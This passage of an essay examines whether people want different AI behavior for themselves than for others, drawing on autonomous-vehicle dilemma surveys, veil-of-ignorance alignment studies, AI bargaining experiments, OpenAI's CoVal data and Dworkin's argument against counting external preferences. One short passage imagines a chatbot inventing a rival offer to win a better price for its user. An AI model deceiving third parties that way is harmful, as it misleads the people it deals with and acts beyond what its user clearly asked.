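This seems odd, because the rule would make each of them safer in the imaginary city. One possible reason is that the rule would bind only people who buy self-driving cars. Someone who keeps her old car could still protect herself first while benefiting from other people's regulated cars. Participants may also have objected to a government deciding who dies, however many lives that saved.

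Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents by putting people off self-driving cars, which could eliminate up to 90 percent of accidents according to an estimate they cite. Suppose the cars would prevent 90 of every 100 road deaths if everyone used them, and the rule would prevent one more. The rule would then increase total deaths if it reduced the number of people using the cars by more than about 1 percent. A fixed limit on a chatbot could backfire in the same way if it drove users to a product with fewer safeguards.

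These results have serious limits. The participants were American online workers who were paid 25 cents each and did not necessarily represent the country. None of them was buying a car, and hardly any had ridden in a self-driving one. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects early opinion on a new public issue and might not last. The scenarios also made every death certain, whereas a real car would have to act on probabilities. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* points out that experiments on these dilemmas have mostly ignored the risk of injury.

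### Passengers, pedestrians and voters

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned German participants to judge emergencies while imagining themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In two experiments with 690 people in total, the scenario was a car carrying one passenger that was about to hit one, two, five or ten pedestrians.

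People were most willing to sacrifice the passenger when they were in the pedestrian's position, least willing when they were in the passenger's position, and in between when they were observers. But most people in the passenger's position would still sacrifice themselves to save several pedestrians. When Mayer and colleagues reversed the numbers, so that one pedestrian's death would save several passengers, people in the pedestrian's position also became more willing to sacrifice themselves.

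Participants might have said they were willing to sacrifice themselves only because it made them look good. To check, Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment that used indirect questioning. In this method, people read two statements, a sensitive one and a harmless one such as "I was born in November or December", and report only whether their answer to both is the same. The researcher can't tell what any individual thinks about the sensitive statement, but can estimate the group's opinion because birth statistics are public. The experiment found that wanting to look good did not explain the willingness to sacrifice oneself.

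This doesn't contradict the earlier surveys. Mayer and colleagues asked what the car should do, not which car people would buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues had also found that people endorse a sacrifice but wouldn't buy a car that makes it. The German experiments show that even moral judgments shift in favor of the person making them. Asking people to be neutral may not fully solve this. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which reports seven studies with more than 10,000 decisions, found that prompting people to think as observers did not necessarily remove bias.

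A Czech survey found no clear gap between what people wanted from a self-driving car they were riding in and what they wanted from all such cars. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, asked some respondents to imagine sitting in a self-driving car when a person slips and falls in front of it. They asked others to imagine voting on how all self-driving cars should behave in that situation. Among the 363 people who finished the survey, 73.3 percent of those who imagined being in the car would have let it kill the pedestrian, compared with 79.7 percent of those who imagined voting. The difference could easily be chance, and self-interested answers would have produced the opposite pattern.

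The survey's scenario involved one passenger and one pedestrian, which may explain the result. Sacrificing the passenger wouldn't save any lives overall, so voters had no greater good to defend against the passengers. In terms of the earlier example, the user's gain equaled the loss to others. Repeating the survey with ten pedestrians would be more informative.

Zackova and Romportl recommend asking people to vote rather than to imagine themselves in the car, because the voters' choices did not vary with their personality or gender. That stability doesn't make the answers fairer, since someone who votes on a rule for all cars may still be thinking about the car she plans to buy.

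### Deciding in advance

The timing of a decision can also change how people treat others. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they would if they were driving.

The first experiment had 96 American participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* Each played ten rounds of a social dilemma with three others, deciding whether to leave the air conditioning on after their car had stopped. Leaving it on was the selfish choice. Half decided in the moment, and the other half programmed the car's decision in advance. Those who programmed the car were more likely to turn the air conditioning off.

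De Melo and colleagues think that programming a machine makes the immediate selfish reward less salient. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), they had expected programming to make people more selfish, because earlier research suggested that acting through a human representative might do so. The project had 1,225 participants, and the effect also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* later found more cooperation with programmed vehicles as well, and *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reported a similar benefit from delegation in another social dilemma.

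If this carries over to chatbots, a person who chooses an assistant's settings in advance may ask it to treat other people more considerately than she would during an argument with her landlord. People also answer surveys in advance, so their answers may be more cooperative than their actual requests. But people can still be self-interested when they decide in advance. Those who preferred protective cars were also planning ahead, and they had much more at stake than a warm car.

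Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people an incentive to cheat and had them delegate a task to machines. People asked for cheating more often when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do.

The two findings are compatible. The participants who programmed the air conditioning had to specify the selfish act themselves, so they couldn't avoid noticing it. A chatbot user can write "get me the best price" and leave the model to decide whether to invent a rival offer. She might not have been willing to type an instruction to lie. A developer could reduce this problem by having the assistant ask its user before it does anything to other people that she hasn't clearly requested.

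### Choosing without knowing your position

Another way to keep self-interest out of an answer is to not tell people which side they will be on. The philosopher John Rawls proposed this in a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance. People behind the veil choose principles for their society without knowing their own social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities, education or psychological dispositions, as *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains. They can't design the principles to suit themselves, so they have to consider how those principles would affect everyone.

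Rawls thought people behind the veil would give priority to whoever is worst off. John Harsanyi, an economist, predicted they would choose whatever produced the most overall. The table shows how these principles can conflict, using invented harvests for four farmers, two of whom receive help from an AI system.

| Farmer | Harvest without AI | AI adds as much as possible | AI helps the worst off |
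|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the farmers can expect an average of 9 if the AI maximizes the total gain and 7.5 if it helps the worst off. Harsanyi would therefore expect her to choose the first, while Rawls would expect her to compare the worst results, 2 and 5, and choose the second. If she knows that she is farmer D, the first option gives her 16 instead of 10, and that advantage may lead her to favor efficiency.

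*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of a similar choice, with 2,508 people in the UK. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four with help from an AI assistant, and earned more money for a bigger harvest. The other three members were bots, though in four of the studies participants believed they were people. Some fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which helped those with the best fields, or help the most disadvantaged. Participants in the control condition knew their field before choosing, while those behind the veil learned it afterward.

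In four of the studies, participants behind the veil were significantly more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. In the two largest, the odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If half of an informed group chose it, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72 percent of the group behind the veil did. The first study estimated an odds ratio of 9.3, but its margin of error was very wide, so the larger studies are a better guide.

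After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off now had a good field and would have gained by switching. In this group, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. The veil had no similar effect on participants who had chosen to maximize the harvest and now had a poor field. Only 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the control group kept that principle.

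Weidinger and colleagues attribute these results to fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness in explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitudes to risk for 6.5 percent. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and fairness is the obvious way to justify helping the disadvantaged. In the fourth study, people knew they were playing with bots, which have no interests to consider, and the veil still made them more likely to help the worst off. Some may have been protecting themselves in case they got a bad field, although their stated attitudes to risk again explained little.

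The veil's effect also depended on how the principles were described. When the fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed participants only charts of the outcomes, the veil had no significant effect. A phrase such as "most disadvantaged" may have prompted people to think about fairness, so a developer's wording of the options could influence the result as much as the veil does.

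Members of the control group chose a principle for the whole group while knowing which principle would benefit them. A survey that asks how AI should behave for everyone puts people in the same position. An employer who says chatbots should limit job applications and an applicant who says they shouldn't may both be describing what suits them. A researcher could instead ask people to choose a rule before telling them whether they will be an applicant or an employer in the scenario, then ask again afterward.

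Even then, the answer would depend on which principles people could choose from. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two, and they suggest also testing a mixed principle that guarantees the worst off a minimum and then maximizes the total. The assistant in their study also had no owner. A person who pays for her own assistant may reasonably expect it to favor her to some extent, and they recommend studying whether ownership changes people's choices.

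### AI agents that bargain for their users

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make this conflict a practical problem because they can deal with other people on their user's behalf. The clearest evidence is about bargaining. If an agent talks a seller down by $10, its user gains the $10 that the seller loses.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models haggle over the prices of real cars, electronics and homes in simulated sales. A weaker model buying from a strong one paid about 1 to 2 percent more than a strong buyer did, and a weaker model selling to a strong one received 7 to 14 percent less than a strong seller did. The models are now old and the sales weren't real, but consumers with small models on their phones could still end up bargaining with merchants who use much more capable ones, as Zhu and colleagues warn.

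*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in real goods for which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In one deal, an employee got the same snowboard he already owned.

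Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market that didn't lead to actual exchanges. In two of these, it randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got an average of $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

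Participants didn't notice the disadvantage of having the weaker model. They rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had gotten them. The participants were employees who had volunteered, and the sums were small, but a developer that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the disadvantage.

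The price differences show how bargaining can become a social dilemma. If the two effects simply add up, giving everyone the stronger model would raise prices by only $0.23 ($2.68 minus $2.45). If the stronger model cost each person an extra dollar per deal, anyone who upgraded alone would come out ahead, but if everyone upgraded, buyers and sellers would each pay a dollar for almost no change in price.

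Better agents may also create deals that benefit both sides, in which case everyone could benefit from having one. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Some of these may have been trades that nobody would otherwise have found, and others may have come at the expense of people with Haiku. If markets where everyone had Opus produced more deals in total, that would suggest that the agents were doing more than shifting money from one participant to another.

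Bargaining can also go wrong when both sides have strong agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites economist Thomas Schelling's argument that someone can gain an advantage by delegating to an agent whose incentives differ from their own. Suppose a bike's owner would accept $50, but her agent refuses anything below $60. A buyer who would pay up to $70 may agree to $60. But if the buyer's agent refuses to go above $55, there is no sale, even though any price between $50 and $70 would have left both people better off.

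The same paper says that agents searching on people's behalf could cause enough congestion to erase the benefit of easier searching. This is the problem with the 200 job applications. When an application takes almost no effort to send, an employer learns less from it about the applicant's interest.

Whether a cost to someone else counts against an agent depends partly on who bears it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with weaker agents could lose out, and discusses proposals to give everyone a basic service or to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. But it also argues that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users. A chatbot that gets someone out of an unfair subscription costs the company money, and few people would want a default that protected the company as much as the customer. They might feel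 differently if a chatbot talked an elderly neighbor into selling a valuable painting for $20.

People don't always want an agent to take as much as it can for them, either. One of Anthropic's employees told his agent that he was dealing with coworkers and wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Restraint can also benefit the user. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that fair AI agents could overcome it, but selfish and altruistic ones couldn't. A user who needs other people's cooperation may therefore do better with a fair agent than with one that always puts her first. That gives her less reason to want special treatment from her own agent, but only if the other side can recognize unfairness. They may not, since participants in Anthropic's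 market rated both models' deals as equally fair.

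## Asking the same people both questions

Much of the evidence so far comes from related subjects such as pornography, self-driving cars and small sums of money. OpenAI has asked the same people both questions about a chatbot's answers. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), and the company changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

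The public dataset contains 18,384 assessments by 1,012 people, about 18 each. In each assessment, one person ranked four chatbot answers twice, first by personal preference and then by what would be best for the world, and gave reasons for both rankings. OpenAI reissued the data in January 2026 as CoVal, short for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics", and added the criteria that participants had written and rated.

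### What participants did

Participants first answered questions about their background and took a short quiz on how to write criteria for judging an answer. They then worked through between 5 and 20 prompts, at a median of about 22 minutes each. The steps for each prompt were always in the same order:

1. Read four answers, flag any that are unacceptable and explain why.
2. Rank the four by your own values and preferences, with ties allowed, and explain the ranking.
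3. Rank them again by what would be best for the world overall, and explain that ranking.
4. Rate how important the question is, how likely you would be to ask it, and whether it has a single correct answer.
5. Rate criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and add your own.

OpenAI wrote the study's prompts, basing them on parts of the Model Spec that people might reasonably dispute. One of these was a principle against responding with erotica or gore, so the data should be relevant to the explicit-fiction example. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, got the answers by having a model list different views of the ideal response and then write a response from each view. They picked four of these responses at random for each prompt.

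If all four answers are nearly alike, people can't reveal a gap between their two rankings. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on everyday requests and found that they mostly expressed secular and individualistic values. When a model wrote four answers independently, often none of them expressed traditional values. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values gave a better spread than drawing answers from all 21.

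Even a varied set of answers can leave out what people want. In one CoVal prompt, a user asks how to design an engineering forum that discourages women from joining, and all four answers offer to help. One participant flagged all four as unacceptable and complained that none told the user this was unethical. That person seems to have wanted a different kind of answer, but could not express that in either ranking.

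### Should people stop eating beef?

Another prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Fourteen people ranked the answers, and the table shows how many put each one first, including ties.

| Answer | What it argues | First for me | First for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It is a personal decision that depends on health, the environment, ethics and culture | 8 | 11 |
| B | Freedom to choose matters more than environmental or ethical concerns | 6 | 6 |
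| C | People shouldn't give up beef, because it is part of their heritage | 1 | 1 |
| D | People should stop, because cows are sentient and suffer needlessly | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the fourteen gave the same ranking both times. Four only made or broke ties. For example, one preferred A to B personally but thought the two would have an equal impact on the world. The remaining two ranked one answer above another for themselves but below it for the world.

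One of those two went from C, B, A, D to A, D, B, C. A standard way to measure such a change is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of answers and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings without ties score 1, and exact opposites score −1. Four answers make six pairs. This person kept A ahead of D but reversed the other five pairs, so

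τ = (1 − 5) / 6 ≈ −0.67

The other person changed much less. They put B first both times, but ranked D above A for themselves and A above D for the world.

A score of −0.67 could be due to chance, since someone who ranked the answers at random the second time would have a one in six chance of reversing at least five pairs. This person's explanations are also hard to reconcile. They had flagged D as unacceptable because a chatbot shouldn't tell people what they must do, then ranked it second best for the world. They put C last for the world because it had nothing to do with giving up beef, though they ranked the same answer first for themselves. The person who made the smaller change had flagged all four answers as unacceptable, including the one they ranked first, because "we all deserve good things". Some of the switching may have been carelessness.

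The same fourteen people also assessed a prompt about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens, and they changed their rankings more often.

| How the two rankings compared | Beef | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 8 people | 6 people |
| Only ties changed | 4 people | 2 people |
| At least one preference reversed | 2 people | 6 people |
| Average tau, adjusted for ties | 0.80 | 0.71 |

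The person who scored −0.67 on beef explained their choices more clearly here. They liked answers that opened with a plain "no" for themselves, but for the world they preferred answers they thought took no side, because "everywhere it is different". They had also chosen a neutral answer for the world on beef, so at least that part of the change was probably deliberate.

Their reason is that an answer meant for everyone has to suit people in more kinds of circumstances than an answer meant for one person. This doesn't fit any of the four sources of the gap described earlier, because it doesn't depend on other people being gullible, careless or bad at choosing for themselves, or on anyone's use harming anyone else.

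Another participant had the opposite preference. They ranked a balanced answer first for themselves, but for the world they preferred one that defended immigrants' freedom to work, which they found more hopeful and community-minded. A survey about restrictions would miss that someone can want a neutral chatbot for themselves and a persuasive one for everyone else.

These two prompts show how the method works, but not how large the gap usually is, because both are about public controversies and three times as many people reversed a preference on one as on the other.

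### Measuring the gap across the whole dataset

OpenAI's pages about the dataset don't report how far the two rankings diverge overall. Hitzig and colleagues analyzed the criteria instead. Participants gave each criterion a single rating rather than rating it separately for themselves and for the world, so those ratings can't be used to measure that divergence.

An analysis of all 18,384 assessments should start with the figures in the last table, then report how often people's first choice changed and whether the most popular answer changed. In both examples, the balanced answer got the most first places in each ranking. A developer who picked a single default by counting first places would therefore have made the same choice with either question, even though several people answered the two questions differently.

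The average also depends on how the researcher weights the prompts. Some prompts have only four sets of rankings, while at least one has about a thousand. If every set counts equally, that prompt has as much influence as about 250 of the prompts with four sets.

The results should be broken down by how likely people were to ask the question themselves. In 41 percent of assessments, participants said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot anything similar, so their "personal" ranking was a guess about a situation they didn't expect to be in. Someone who would never request an explicit story gives up nothing by ranking a refusal first both times, so the people who would request one tell us more about whether users accept limits on things they want.

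Comparing questions of fact with questions of value is also useful. In 29 percent of assessments, participants thought the prompt had a single correct answer. For these prompts, people might want gentler wording for the public than for themselves, but they have less reason to want a different answer. If their two rankings diverged as much on these prompts as on the others, noise would be a likely explanation.

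Measuring the noise directly would take new data. Suppose researchers had some people rank the same answers by personal preference twice, a week apart, and 15 percent reversed at least one pair. If 25 percent of a similar group reversed a pair when the second ranking was about the world, the change of question would account for only about 10 percentage points. OpenAI invited 685 participants back for a later study, on prompts they had already seen. But only one of the three answers they ranked came from the original set, so no pair of answers appeared in both rounds.

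The written reasons may be the most valuable part of the data. Researchers could group them by type, such as a belief that others are easily misled or a concern about people who don't use chatbots, and have a second person group a sample independently. This would show which reasons people give when nobody has suggested one, though people don't always know their own reasons.

### What order and wording can do to the answers

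Every participant ranked the answers for themselves first and for the world immediately afterward. The easiest way to finish the second ranking is to copy the first, and two of the eight people with identical beef rankings reused their explanations almost word for word, though they may sincerely have had the same reasons both times. But being asked a second question can also make people think their answer should be different. The fixed order could therefore have made the gap look smaller or larger than it is, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

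Randomizing the order would solve much of this. Researchers could then compare only the first rankings people gave, "for me" in one group and "for the world" in the other, so that no earlier answer could influence them. Purcell and colleagues' American study of AI tools used a similar design. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in this comparison. On the immigration prompt, three people moved the balanced answer into sole first place for the world and one moved it out, but a comparison of groups would show only a net gain of two. It would be better to ask everyone both questions in random order, then report both the group comparison and how each person's two rankings differed.

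The phrase "best for the world" is a bigger problem, because participants understood it in at least three ways. One participant considered what suits other users, and favored the balanced answer on beef because it was "applicable to most people". Another predicted what would be popular, and chose an answer on immigration partly because "the world would agree" with it. A third considered consequences, and worried that answers based on narrow economic theories "might not serve humanity as a whole".

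These readings can lead to different rankings. A person could think that most users would like the balanced answer on beef, but that the answer telling them to stop eating it would do the most good for the climate and for cows. None of the fourteen gave that as a reason, even though it would have been a natural response to the prompt. Perhaps they didn't believe it, or were thinking only about the people reading the answer.

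The first ranking has a similar problem, because OpenAI asked people to rank by their personal values as well as their preferences, and many people's values concern how others should live. One participant, explaining a personal ranking on immigration, worried that words such as "capitalism" and "proletariat" could confuse people. If concern for others already affects the personal ranking, the two rankings will look more alike than if participants had considered only their own use in the first.

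A clearer survey would ask separately about other users and about the world. It should also let people reject all four answers and describe what they want instead.

### Asking for personal opinion only

Meta tried to collect only people's own preferences for its Community Alignment dataset. Zhang and colleagues gathered 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", the instructions told people to ignore "what you think the company or others might value". This request was unusually direct, since many datasets of human "preferences" ask people to judge answers by somebody else's rules.

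The instructions still left some room for opinions about AI behavior for everyone else. Researchers asked people to rank answers by their values as well as their interests, and told them that their input would "help shape the future of AI-generated content". A devout person might reasonably take that as an invitation to vote for making chatbots in general more religious. Participants explained 44 percent of their choices, so researchers could check how often they mentioned other people.

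Meta's ready-made prompts also left out politics, health and misinformation, subjects where people might be especially likely to want something different for others. Participants could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but they never ranked the answers a second time for other people or the world, so the dataset can't measure a self-other gap. Comparing its results with CoVal's world rankings wouldn't measure the gap either, because the people, prompts and answers all differ.

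The answers offered can affect the results of even a purely personal question. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues offered three answers chosen to represent different values, plus one model's default answer. The default usually favored individual self-expression over economic and physical security, so people often had two answers favoring self-expression when the other three varied on that dimension. Including the default in the analysis made the participants as a whole look more attached to self-expression. A developer could make the same mistake with explicit fiction by offering three versions of a story and one refusal, then treating the share who chose any story as a measure of public support.

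### What I would do and what most people would accept

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) also asked people a pair of questions in *Whose Norms?*, a study of how language models weigh local customs against personal preferences, but the questions were about everyday conduct rather than chatbot behavior. In the study, 200 people in five countries read about situations in which a person's own preference conflicts with a local custom. They reported what they would do themselves, and then what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. In one situation from the wider project, a restaurant customer in the United States can leave a 15 to 20 percent tip or just round up the bill.

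The table shows how often they chose the personal preference over the custom in response to each question.

| Participants' country | What I would do | What most people would consider appropriate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

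Brazilians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought others would approve of, while South Africans allowed themselves less. Borah and colleagues point out that this pattern doesn't match the usual ranking of countries from individualistic to collectivist. They suggest that people may allow themselves less because they choose the polite option even when they don't think anyone requires it.

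The second question asks people to predict other people's opinions, which is different from asking what is best. Someone could expect most people to disapprove of a chatbot that writes explicit stories and still think it should write them. The instructions also explained that one option followed the local expectation and the other followed the person's preference, which may have hinted at the answer. Like OpenAI, the researchers listed the personal question first.

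Participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations in their own country, possibly because people notice more variety in groups they know well. If so, a question about "the world" may lead people to imagine a more uniform public than the one that uses chatbots.

With only 200 participants, the figure for any one country is uncertain, but the differences between countries suggest that an average could mislead. The simple average of the five gaps is less than 2 points, which would suggest that people hardly distinguish between the two questions. An overall figure from CoVal could mislead in the same way. Its participants all had to read English, 42 percent were between 25 and 34, and 63 percent lived in the United States, Mexico or South Africa. Only 38 of the 1,012 lived in India.

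## Should wishes about other people's AI count?

Even if a survey showed exactly what each person wants for themselves and for everyone else, a developer would still have to decide whether the wishes about everyone else should count. Suppose 40 out of 100 users want a chatbot to write explicit stories for them, and the other 60 want it to refuse those 40. The 40 users' wish counts in favor of writing the stories. Should the 60 users' wish count against it in the same way?

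The 60 have an external preference, a preference about what other people should have or do. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) argued in 1977 that a fair count of people's wishes should leave out external preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews that argument and many of the replies to it.

### Ronald Dworkin's argument

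Dworkin was discussing utilitarianism, in the version that favors whichever policy best satisfies people's preferences in total. One of his examples was a state law school that excludes Black applicants. A white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances of getting in, which is a personal preference. Or he might support it out of contempt for Black people, which is an external preference. Dworkin thought utilitarianism appeals to people because it puts everyone's wishes on a par, and that external preferences spoil this. His argument runs roughly like this:

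1. A fair total counts each person once.
2. Counting my wish about your life gives my side extra weight, because your chances then depend on what others think of you as well as on what they want for themselves.
3. So a fair total leaves such wishes out.

Suppose a developer has time to improve either a chatbot's stories or its spreadsheets. Five users want better stories and four want better spreadsheets. If each wish has a strength of 1, stories win by 5 to 4. Now suppose the four spreadsheet users also think adults shouldn't spend their evenings reading machine-written fiction, again with a strength of 1 each. If the developer counts these wishes too, spreadsheets win by 8 to 5, and the story readers lose because four people disapprove of how they spend their evenings.

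Dworkin's description of this as "a form of double counting" is misleading. If the four had wanted spreadsheets both for work and for their household budgets, the total would also have been 8 to 5, and nobody would have objected, because people who want something for two reasons often want it more. The problem must therefore be that one of the wishes concerns other people's lives. Chang points out that counting this wish looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count.

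The first premise is also less simple than it sounds. In an essay reprinted in Nino's anthology *Rights* (1992), H. L. A. Hart discusses the utilitarian maxim that everybody is "to count for one, nobody for more than one." The maxim gives equal weight to equally strong satisfactions, whoever has them, so someone with more or stronger wishes has more influence on the total.

The developer could instead give each person one vote. Stories would then win 5 to 4, whatever the spreadsheet users thought of them. External preferences could still change the result if people with nothing at stake voted. If two people who use neither feature voted for spreadsheets because they disapproved of the stories, spreadsheets would win 6 to 5.

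Those two people are the best case for Hart's reply to Dworkin that leaving out external preferences is "undercounting". Each has one wish about the matter, and Dworkin would count neither. If they care a great deal about what their society reads, ignoring their wishes hardly looks like equal concern.

Hart is right that arithmetic can't settle this. But Dworkin's rule treats people alike in one respect: it ignores everyone's wishes about other people's lives, including any the story readers have. It also still fully counts what the two objectors want from their own chatbots. To show that the rule is fair, Dworkin needed a reason to count people's wishes about their own lives but not their wishes about other people's.

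### Why the content of a wish might matter

Dworkin later wrote that he had meant the phrase about double counting "to summarize the argument, not to make it". His fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian believes everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so she thinks the Nazi's view is false. If she counts his preference like any other, she helps bring about the unequal treatment her theory condemns.

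Chang agrees with the conclusion but thinks it goes too far to call the utilitarian's position a contradiction. A utilitarian can reject a theory and still think that its believers benefit when their preferences are satisfied. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take this position, and would count every preference, however objectionable. But this makes policy depend on how many people hold a mistaken view and how strongly they hold it. Chang compares such a utilitarian to a political pollster, who asks what others believe to be true rather than working out what is true.

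The number of people who disapprove also matters. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing it was there upset them. If the majority is large enough, removing the minority could increase total satisfaction. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by replying that the hatred would have to be fantastically intense, but Chang notes that a larger majority would have the same effect.

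Chatbots have enough users for many people's weak objections to outweigh a smaller group's strong preferences. Suppose one million adults each gain 50 units of satisfaction from a certain kind of story, and 450 million others each lose 0.2 units from knowing it is available. The losses total 90 million units and the gains only 50 million. Counting disapproval at a tenth of its strength would reduce the losses to 9 million and protect these readers. But it wouldn't protect a group of 100,000, whose gains would total only 5 million. Chang would therefore exclude external preferences entirely instead of discounting them.

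A developer can exclude external preferences only if it can recognize them. A woman might say that explicit stories on strangers' phones upset her, and that being upset is a fact about her own life. If that makes her objection personal, then almost any external preference can be relabeled as personal and counted. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower by a personal benefit, perhaps one limited to a person's own sensory or physical experiences. On that reading, the woman has a personal preference against seeing an explicit story on her own screen, but not against one on a stranger's phone.

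A personal preference can still have a moral basis. Dworkin suggested not counting even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because it depends on a view about other people. Chang objects that a planner who ignored such wishes would have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, since the satisfaction they get from it wouldn't count. He would count moral preferences when they concern how people live their own lives. If a vegetarian tells her chatbot never to suggest meat, the developer should respect that, even if her reason is that nobody should eat animals, but her wish that it refuse to give anyone else a beef stew recipe is an external preference.

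Many objections to how other people use AI also remain once external preferences are excluded. A novelist who expects to lose income to machine-written fiction and a job applicant competing with 200 automated applications both have a personal stake, so their complaints still count. The white applicant's hope of facing less competition counts for the same reason, so following Dworkin's rule isn't enough to make a policy just.

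### Kind wishes

The rule excludes kind wishes as well as contemptuous ones. If a mother wants chatbots to be patient with her adult son, who takes a long time to explain what he means, Dworkin wouldn't count her wish because it is about what someone else should get. That seems harsh, but the worry about double counting is more convincing here than for wishes based on disapproval.

Suppose two users, Maya and Victor, would benefit equally from a chatbot that remembers past conversations, but the developer can offer the feature to only one of them. Ten of Maya's friends want her to have it, each as strongly as she does. Nobody besides Victor has thought about whether he should have it. If the developer counts the friends' wishes, Maya's claim is eleven times as strong as Victor's, simply because more people care about her. Chang cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who would leave concern for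 other people's welfare out of the count to avoid this result.

Dworkin's argument about the Nazi doesn't cover Maya's friends, because affection isn't a rival political theory. Chang would exclude their wishes anyway, because those wishes favor some people over others.

Impartial kindness is different. Suppose that each of *n* people gives every other person's interests a weight of *a*, on top of a weight of 1 for their own. Each person's interests then receive a total weight of

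1 + (*n* − 1)*a*

This is the same for everyone, so including these wishes multiplies all the interests by the same number. That doesn't change which policy comes out best, so a developer can leave them out.

The mother may still deserve to be heard, because she knows things about her son that the developer doesn't. She might report, for example, that he gives up when a chatbot interrupts him with a follow-up question. The developer can use that as evidence about what is good for him without counting his interests twice.

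### Judgments that don't belong in the total

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished between subjective and ethical preferences. Subjective preferences are what people actually want, including the extra weight they give to themselves, their family and their friends. Ethical preferences are how they rank outcomes when they consider everyone's interests impartially. Chang calls these personal and moral preferences, and notes that Harsanyi used only the personal ones to calculate social welfare.

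The reason is that an ethical preference may itself be an estimate of the total. If five friends each work out that a restaurant bill comes to $100, they can use their answers to check the sum, but nobody adds the answers to the bill and pays $600. Similarly, someone who says that a chatbot would do most good by refusing explicit stories may be estimating how everyone's gains and losses add up. Her estimate can be right or wrong, but it shouldn't be added to the total as another gain or loss.

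Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, which can't oblige us to help one person hurt another out of spite. He later accepted Dworkin's broader rule, which also excludes kind wishes for other people. The table shows how each approach would treat five wishes.

| Wish | Kaplow and Shavell | Harsanyi's earlier view | Dworkin |
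|---|---|---|---|
| "I want explicit stories for myself." | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| "I don't want to compete with 200 automated applications." | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| "I want chatbots to be patient with my son." | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| "Nobody should have explicit stories, because they degrade people." | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| "I'd like my ex-husband's chatbot to give him bad advice." | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

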